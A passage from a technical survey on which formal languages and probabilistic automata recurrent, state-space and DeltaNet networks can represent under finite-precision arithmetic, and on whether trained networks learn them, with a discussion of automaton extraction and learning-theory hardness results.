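However, clamping can make a network more powerful if its hidden values interact. Suppose the range is $-127$ to 127, and the chip subtracts 127 from a value, clamps the result, and then adds 127. The value 5 becomes $-122$ and then 5 again, while $-5$ becomes $-132$, clamps to $-127$, and ends at 0. This is the ReLU function, although the formula contains only additions. Nowak and colleagues point out that a linear network with an unrestricted matrix can therefore simulate every finite automaton if it clamps in this way.

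### Mamba and the star-free languages

The impossibility result for parity goes back to Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. They allow unlimited bits before the binary point but only a fixed number after it. Under repeated input, each hidden value then converges or grows steadily. Their models normalise hidden values before reading them, which turns steady growth into a constant output. The proof depends on this normalisation, because without it a network could count the $a$'s in an integer of unlimited size and read off the last bit.

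They also prove that diagonal models with non-negative multipliers recognise a regular language exactly when it is star-free, meaning that we can define it from single symbols using concatenation, "and", "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. The language $\varepsilon, ab, abab, \dots$ is star-free because its non-empty strings are those that start with $a$, end with $b$ and never contain $aa$ or $bb$. The language of strings with an even number of $a$'s is not star-free. Because Sarrof and colleagues allow unlimited integers, their models can also recognise some non-regular languages, such as $a^nb^nc^n$.

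In an appendix, Sarrof and colleagues state that their negative results still hold if the network can use only finitely many values. The 4-bit example, which has only 16 values, is a counterexample, so their claim needs an additional assumption about the arithmetic, such as rounding that preserves order.

Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, make this assumption explicit. They require a fixed number of bits, clamping at the ends of the range, and operations that preserve order. Their logic describes a position in a string by what came before it, with operators such as "since". The formula "$a$ since $b$" means there has been a $b$, and every symbol after the last $b$ has been an $a$. A diagonal layer can track this with one value that becomes 1 on a $b$, stays the same on an $a$, and becomes 0 on anything else. This logic defines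 exactly the star-free languages, and diagonal models can evaluate all of its formulas.

Alsmann and colleagues also study models that apply the same matrix at every step, whatever the input. These can count positions modulo any number $m$ by moving a 1 around a ring of $m$ hidden values. The matrix contains only zeros and ones, so rounding doesn't affect the count. If $a$ is the only letter in the alphabet, counting positions modulo 2 gives the parity of the $a$'s. This fails with a second letter, and Sarrof and colleagues prove under their own assumptions that a wide class of these models cannot track parity. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that models with a fixed matrix cannot evaluate "since" either. Networks that combine both types of layer recognise all regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve.

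If precision grows logarithmically with string length, diagonal models can also compare how often different properties have held so far. This lets them recognise $a^nb^nc^n$ without unlimited integers.

### Complex multipliers

Sarrof and colleagues show that diagonal models can count modulo any $k$ if their multipliers are complex numbers that depend on the input. Each $a$ rotates the state by $360/k$ degrees. For $k = 3$ the multiplier is $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$, which floating-point arithmetic cannot represent exactly.

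Rounding does not necessarily break this counter. Suppose we write all numbers in eighths and round after each complete multiplication. The multiplier becomes $(-4 + 7i)/8$. A state that starts at $8$ eighths moves to $-4 + 7i$, then to $-4 - 7i$, then back to $8$. The exact products in the second and third steps are $-4.125 - 7i$ and $8.125$, and rounding removes both errors. The order argument of Nowak and colleagues does not apply here, because multiplication by a complex number mixes two real hidden values.

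### Negative eigenvalues and reflections

For non-diagonal matrices, the eigenvalues take the role of the multipliers. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proves that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can track parity only if some update matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. It also proves that such a network cannot count modulo 3 if its update matrices are triangular.

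The parity theorem covers DeltaNet, whose update matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a unit vector and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, the matrix can be a reflection, which has the eigenvalue $-1$. One such reflection swaps two hidden values.

The proof works out how the states behave in exact arithmetic and uses finite precision only to conclude that states very close together look the same. Rounding inside the update can break this argument. The following example simplifies a construction from Steifer (2026), *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. We store every number as a multiple of ¼ and round after each operation, with ties going towards zero. Let $\beta = \tfrac34$ and $k = (-\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$, which is $(-0.707, 0.707)$ rounded. We write the state in units of ¼.

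| Step | From state (2, 3) | From state (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $k$ and round | −1 and 2 | −2 and 1 |
| Add | 1 | −1 |
| Multiply by $\beta$ and round | 1 | −1 |
| Multiply by $k$ and round | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Subtract from the state | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |

If the network applies this update for every $a$ and leaves the state alone otherwise, it tracks parity. Yet the eigenvalues of the matrix are 1 and about 0.16, both positive, so in exact arithmetic the difference between the two values would shrink at each step and never change sign. The theorem of Grazzi and colleagues therefore doesn't cover every way of rounding. The example works only because the rounding errors are as large as the state, which in 32-bit floating point happens only near $10^{-45}$, so a trained network is unlikely to rely on it.

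Siems and colleagues extend DeltaNet by applying several reflections for each symbol. Any rearrangement of $m$ objects takes at most $m-1$ swaps, so $n$ reflections per symbol let a layer track any sequence of rearrangements of $n+1$ objects. For example, four reflections are enough to follow five cups in a shell game. With enough reflections and several layers, these networks recognise every regular language.

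They also prove that two layers of DeltaNet with one reflection per symbol can track the rotations and reflections of any regular polygon. They state the theorem for finite precision, but most of these reflections have matrices with irrational entries. A chip can store the reflections of a square exactly, using 0, 1 and $-1$, but those of an equilateral triangle involve $\sqrt3/2$. Whether the rounded network remains correct on strings of any length depends on the arithmetic, as with the complex counter.

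### Recurrence combined with attention

Some recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next, alternate DeltaNet layers with attention layers, which can access any earlier token. Steifer constructs a task that needs both kinds of layer. The network reads a table of $n$ bits and then a marker pointing to one of them. It must output that bit, flipped if the table contains an odd number of ones.

- A network with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers answers immediately. The DeltaNet layer tracks parity, and the attention layers find the marker and look up the bit.
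- A network with only DeltaNet layers needs at least $n-1$ bits of memory, however much working it writes out before answering. When it finishes reading the table, it doesn't yet know which bit it will need. The correct answers for all $n$ markers distinguish at least $2^{n-1}$ tables, so its state must too.
- A network of fixed depth with only attention layers must write out working whose length grows as a power of the input length. Otherwise we could turn it into a constant-depth circuit for parity that is smaller than any such circuit can be.

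These results assume a fixed number of bits per value, though some sums inside an operation may use more. Network width may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so the construction gives a different network for each length. Steifer contrasts this with an earlier separation result for the model Olmo Hybrid. That result assumes logarithmic precision, and its limit on attention also depends on an unproved conjecture.

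### From recognising strings to giving them probabilities

All these theorems are about recognising strings or giving correct answers. A model over $\{a\}$ that can stop only after an even number of $a$'s illustrates what they imply for language models. After an even number it stops or emits $a$ with probability ½ each, and after an odd number it always emits $a$. So $p(a^{2n}) = 2^{-(n+1)}$, and a two-state deterministic PFSA generates this distribution.

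A diagonal network with non-negative multipliers and floating-point arithmetic cannot represent this model. After enough $a$'s its state stays constant, and so does its probability of stopping. More generally, if a network represents a language model exactly, we can test whether a string is in the model's support by checking that the network gives every symbol in the string, and the stop symbol after it, nonzero probability. So if a family of networks cannot recognise a language even with this check added, it cannot represent any language model whose support is that language.

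The limitation also affects models whose support is easy to recognise. Suppose a model stops with probability 0.4 after an even number of $a$'s and 0.1 after an odd number. Its support is the set of all strings of $a$'s, which is star-free, but the same argument shows that the network cannot represent the model. So we have to look at the PFSA's state changes as well as its support.

Positive results need one more step, because a language model must output probabilities and a recogniser only has to output yes or no. Sarrof and colleagues also prove their positive results for a task closer to language modelling, listing the symbols that could come next, but without their probabilities. Their construction tracks the state of an automaton, so the network represents the language model if its output layer can turn each state into the right next-symbol distribution. Diagonal networks with non-negative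 multipliers, floating-point arithmetic and such an output layer therefore represent exactly the language models of deterministic PFSAs that settle into one state when any string repeats. This conclusion is not in the papers, but the class is the same one that Yang and colleagues found for one kind of transformer.

A network with a 32-bit floating-point counter could still match the model that stops only after an even number of $a$'s almost perfectly, because the strings too long for the counter have a total probability below $10^{-2{,}500{,}000}$. But its output layer would have to switch between two distributions about 16 million times as the count grows. If the network instead stores a sign that flips with each $a$, the output layer only has to distinguish two values.

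The table lists the assumptions for each kind of network and the languages it can recognise. The last column shows whether the network, given a suitable output layer, can represent the model that stops only after an even number of $a$'s.

| Network | Arithmetic | Languages it can recognise | Even stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman, extra steps allowed | Exact fractions of any length | All that a Turing machine can | Yes |
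| Elman | Fixed number of bits | All regular languages | Yes |
| Diagonal, multipliers ≥ 0 | Floating point or clamped integers | Exactly the star-free languages | No |
| Diagonal, multipliers ≥ 0, normalised output | Unlimited integer part, fixed fractional part | Star-free languages and some non-regular ones | No |
| Diagonal, multipliers ≥ 0 | Unsigned integers that wrap | Only regular languages whose cycles have power-of-two lengths | Yes, in one layer |
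| Diagonal, multipliers of either sign | Floating point | Only regular languages whose cycles have power-of-two lengths | Yes, in one layer |
| Same matrix for every symbol | Fixed number of bits, clamped | Includes position counts modulo any number | Yes |
| Diagonal and fixed-matrix layers mixed | Fixed number of bits, clamped | Includes all regular languages in AC⁰ | Yes |
| DeltaNet, $\beta \le 1$ | Exact updates, rounded at the end | Not parity | No |
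| DeltaNet, $\beta \le 1$ | Multiples of ¼, rounded at every operation | Includes parity | Yes |
| DeltaProduct, enough reflections and layers | Finite precision, rounding rule not specified | All regular languages | Yes |

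## Do trained networks learn the distributions they could represent?

The proofs in the earlier sections choose a network's weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to fit a finite sample of strings, so it may never reach the weights that a proof describes. Experiments on trained networks involve three separate questions:

- Does some setting of the weights represent the target distribution?
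- Does training find such weights, at least approximately?
- Does the trained network stay accurate on strings longer than its training strings?

For example, a Heaviside network with four neurons can track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. But when Butoi and colleagues trained Elman networks with about 64,000 parameters to recognise these strings, the networks classified only 71% of the test strings correctly on average. Most of the test strings were longer than any in training.

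### Training on strings from a known automaton

If the training strings come from a PFSA, we know the correct next-symbol distribution after every prefix, so we can measure the error in a network's predicted probabilities. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained LSTMs and transformers on such strings. One of their automata generates strings that either consist only of $a$'s or start with $b$ and contain an odd number of $b$'s.

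They measure error by relative entropy, which we can split up by prefix:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_{x}\pi(x)\sum_{s} p(s\mid x)\log\frac{p(s\mid x)}{q(s\mid x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the automaton, $q$ is the network, $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a string begins with $x$, and $s$ ranges over the symbols and EOS. In a deterministic PFSA each prefix leads to one state, so grouping the terms by state gives the network's error at each state.

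As the training data contained more visits to the state for an odd number of $b$'s, the transformer's error at that state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. For each set of 500 training strings, the researchers trained ten networks of each type and kept the best. They also gave the networks the automaton's full next-symbol distribution at every position, which is more information than ordinary text provides.

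The paper is mainly about how to measure the effect of data. To find out how many examples of a pattern a network needs, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues sample strings that contain the pattern an exact number of times, without changing which automata they use. If they instead sampled strings from many automata and compared errors by how often the pattern occurred, the comparison could be confounded, because automata that rarely produce the pattern may differ from the others in ways that also affect learning.

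Suppose an automaton emits $a$ or stops with probability ½ each, and we want two strings with three $a$'s in total. A string has $n$ $a$'s with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, so the splits 0+3, 1+2, 2+1 and 3+0 each have probability $\tfrac1{32}$. The sampler therefore picks one of the four uniformly at random and generates strings to match. For larger automata, the sampler replaces each transition probability with a list with one entry per possible count, and combines the lists so that counts add up along a path.

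In tests on random automata with 50 states and ten symbols, ordinary sampling produced an error on a symbol that at first rose as the symbol became more common, and fell only after about 250 occurrences. With exact counts, the error fell as the count grew. The researchers say the error rose at first under ordinary sampling because the automata that rarely emitted the symbol happened to be easier to learn. They trained each type of network at a single size without tuning it, and they don't present the results as a full comparison of LSTMs and transformers.

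### Which automata are hard to learn

The largest study of random automata is an older paper, *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024). Borenstein, Svete and colleagues generated 2,100 deterministic PFSAs with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, sampled 20,000 strings from each, and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and 15,000 transformers. They estimated the relative entropy by subtracting the automaton's exact entropy from each network's loss on held-out strings.

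The table shows how much the relative entropy changes, in bits per string, when one property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the automaton's score matrix | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

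The score matrix has one column per state, holding the scores that softmax turns into that state's next-symbol distribution. Borenstein and colleagues use the earlier softmax bottleneck argument to prove that an equivalent softmax network needs at least as many hidden values as the rank of this matrix. The bound should be one lower, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax. For example, an automaton that emits $a$ or stops with probability ½ each has a score matrix of rank one, but a network can match the automaton with no hidden values.

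When all properties have their average values, the fitted relative entropy is 8.7 bits for LSTMs and 13.5 for transformers. At 8.7 bits, the network typically gives a string a probability about 400 times too small. These errors don't show that the networks couldn't do better, because each was trained for only about 1,100 weight updates, with the same settings for every automaton. Every automaton supplied 20,000 strings, so those with more states tended to provide fewer examples of each state. The experimenters set the number of states, but the average length and the entropy depended on the random weights, so the paper's estimates for these two properties may be confounded in the way Snæbjarnarson and colleagues describe.

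Both studies use deterministic automata, so they don't test whether training finds anything like the construction by Svete and colleagues, in which a ReLU network tracks a probability for every state of a non-deterministic PFSA.

### Longer strings

Butoi and colleagues trained Elman networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings for each of 18 languages. The training set for each language had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500 symbols. Half of the attempts to generate a wrong string made a few random edits to a correct one, because uniformly random strings are often easy to reject.

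They ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, the validation strings, which determine when training stops, had at most 40 symbols. This tests how a network extends a pattern when nothing in the data shows how it should continue. In the second, the validation strings had up to 80 symbols, which favours networks that work on longer strings. The table gives the mean accuracy of ten networks for the first and the accuracy of the best of 40 for the second.

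| Language | Elman, mean | Elman, best | LSTM, mean | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 71% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Moves on a ring of five positions | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Brackets of two types, depth at most three | 95% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| More 1s than 0s | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| A string, a marker, and the string reversed | 70% | 95% | 74% | 95% |

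Butoi and colleagues call the second experiment a test of expressivity, but a failure there doesn't show that a network cannot represent a language. In the ring task, each string lists steps (left, right or stay) and ends with the final position. An automaton with six states and eight symbols recognises this language, so Minsky's construction gives a network of 48 neurons that does too. None of the trained networks exceeded 93% accuracy. They had trouble with strings in the right format that ended in the wrong digit, and neither larger networks nor more training data solved the problem. Since a network can represent the language, the limit must come from training.

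A score of 100% on 5,010 test strings is good evidence that a network is correct on strings up to length 500, but it doesn't establish that the network is correct on all strings. High scores below 100% can also be misleading. On binary addition, the Elman networks and LSTMs reached 92%, but all their errors were on strings with the right format and a wrong sum, which are the strings that test whether the network can add.

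This work follows a 2023 study by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, which trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. LSTMs generalised to longer strings on tasks that need a finite memory or a counter, and only networks with an added stack or tape did so on harder tasks. But the networks transformed strings instead of recognising them, and Butoi and colleagues found different results for several of the corresponding recognition tasks. For example, Delétang and colleagues report perfect accuracy for recurrent networks on the ring task, where a network had to predict the final digit but not check the string's format.

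### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Another way to study what a network has learned is to build an automaton that imitates it. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extract deterministic PFSAs from language models. Their algorithm adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 method for learning an automaton by asking questions about it.

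1. The algorithm builds a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the probability that the network gives to the last symbol of the suffix, after the prefix and the rest of the suffix. At first the suffixes are single symbols and EOS, so each row is a next-symbol distribution.
2. It treats two rows as equal if no two corresponding entries differ by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. It adds a prefix to the table only if no existing row equals it. If two equal rows become unequal after the same symbol, it adds a suffix that tells them apart.
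3. It groups equal rows into states. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 show why this is difficult: each is within 0.1 of the next, but the first and last are not. The algorithm splits groups until all rows in a group are equal and each symbol leads from one group to only one other.
4. It compares the automaton with the network on up to 500 sampled strings. If their next-symbol distributions differ by more than the tolerance after some prefix, it adds that prefix to the table and repeats.

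In 2019 Weiss and colleagues tested this on two-layer LSTMs trained on strings from small automata. For ten such networks, they recovered the original states and transitions exactly, including those of an automaton that cycles through nine states. They also used ten data sets from a competition on next-symbol prediction, including some from natural language, software and biology. On one small synthetic language, the extracted automaton and the LSTM disagreed on the most likely next symbol in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the best $n$-gram model. On six of the ten data sets, $n$-gram models matched the LSTM much more closely than the extracted automaton did. On one of these, the $n$-gram model disagreed with the LSTM 8% of the time and the automaton disagreed 44% of the time.

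The automaton for $ab^nc$ from earlier, which has no deterministic equivalent, shows how much error a tolerance can allow. If we run the algorithm on the automaton's exact probabilities with a tolerance of 0.1, the chances of $c$ after $ab$, $abb$ and $abbb$ are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.10, so all these prefixes share a state. The algorithm returns a deterministic PFSA with four states, which passes the comparison because its next-symbol probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.08. But its total variation distance from the original is about 0.09, and it gives the string with 50 $b$'s about 1/48 of its true probability.

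Another way to extract an automaton from a trained network is to merge hidden states directly. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) trained Elman networks with 100 neurons to recognise the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. They then used the network to label 300 short strings and stored the strings in a tree with one state per prefix. They merged two states if the network accepted both prefixes or rejected both, and the two hidden vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Finally, they minimised the automaton.

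The extracted automaton matched the network on all test strings of up to 50 symbols for six of the languages. For the seventh, it was 99.6% accurate, and extraction found the correct automaton in three of five runs. Extraction also needed far fewer labelled strings after 20 epochs of training than after two, although the network had perfect accuracy both times. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that further training moves hidden vectors that represent the same state closer together.

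Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, apply a similar idea to real data. They train an Elman network to inflect words, such as turning "run" into "runs", and build an automaton from clusters of its hidden vectors. On unseen words, the automata for Tajik and Cebuano were as accurate as ones that experts had built by hand, at 94% and 87% respectively. For Tagalog, the automaton reached 38%, compared with 78% for the experts' version. These figures don't measure how closely the automata match the networks. The researchers also changed the training to encourage well-separated clusters, so the results may not apply to ordinarily trained networks.

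Close agreement on sampled strings is still limited evidence. If 500 random strings reveal no difference, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such strings would reveal one, but the network may behave differently on strings that are rarely sampled. As explained earlier, no general procedure can rule this out. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) point out that an earlier method for extracting grammars of nested structures queried the network only on well-formed strings, so it could not detect errors on any others. Their version also tests strings that are not well-formed.

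### What learning theory rules out

Mark Gold's 1967 theorem is about learning a language, meaning a set of strings, from examples. A learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and in any order, with every string appearing eventually. After each string it guesses a grammar, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on one correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language, so no single learner can succeed for all regular languages.

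The proof is simplest over a single letter. A learner that succeeds on every finite language must eventually guess $\{a\}$ if we show it only $a$. We then show it $a$ and $aa$ until it guesses $\{a, aa\}$, and so on. The learner sees every string of $a$'s but changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on the infinite language of all such strings.

The theorem doesn't limit the learner's computing time, but it assumes that the examples can come in the worst possible order and that the learner must find an exact grammar. A language model's training data is usually closer to a random sample, so a string's frequency is also informative. Gold also proved that a learner can learn all regular languages and many others if it is told which strings are not in the language. The recognition experiments provide this information. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes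 a theorem by Ray Solomonoff in which a learner only has to predict the next symbol. For data from any computable distribution, the expected error of an ideal predictor tends to zero, but no program can compute this predictor's probabilities exactly.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant (1994) studied a learner that receives random strings from an unknown distribution, each labelled by whether a finite automaton accepts it, and must classify new strings from the same distribution. They proved that if certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are hard, every polynomial-time method fails to do even slightly better than guessing on some automata and distributions. This holds whatever form the learned classifier takes, so it also covers neural networks.

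The proof shows how a learner could be used to break encryption. Anyone can encrypt random messages with a public key and label each result with one bit of the original message. An automaton of polynomial size that contains the secret key can compute this bit if the input repeats the encrypted message, and some numbers computed from it, often enough. A learner that predicted the labels would therefore reveal information about secret messages.

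Later results show that learning remains hard in some settings that might have made it easier. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* that regular expressions are hard to learn even if the strings are uniformly random. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) show in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* that finite automata are still hard to learn when the learner also sees which symbols can follow each prefix. One way to see why is to append its label to each string $x$. Both 0 and 1 can follow every prefix of $x$, so only the last symbol is informative.

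Queries make learning much easier, as *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) explains. Angluin's algorithm learns a finite automaton in polynomial time if it can ask about any string and request counterexamples. This is why extracting an automaton from a network can be easy even if learning the automaton from random strings is not. Learning only to generate valid strings may also be easier. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that the result of Bhattamishra and colleagues doesn't immediately carry over to this task.

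A similar limit applies to learning probabilities. For example, a deterministic PFSA could emit 100 fair random bits and then one more bit, which with probability 0.9 is the parity of a secret subset of the first 100 and otherwise is the opposite. The automaton needs at most 202 states, so a Heaviside network with 404 neurons can represent it. But learning it from samples means finding the secret subset, a problem called learning parity with noise that has no known efficient algorithm. A network that treats the last bit as a fair coin has a loss of 101 bits per string, only about 0.5% above the best possible, although its total variation distance from the automaton is 0.4.

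These theorems describe the hardest cases in a class, so they don't predict how training will go on a particular automaton. In the parity task of Butoi and colleagues, every 1 counts, so the network doesn't have to find a secret subset. The best Elman networks and LSTMs solved this task perfectly on strings of up to 500 symbols.
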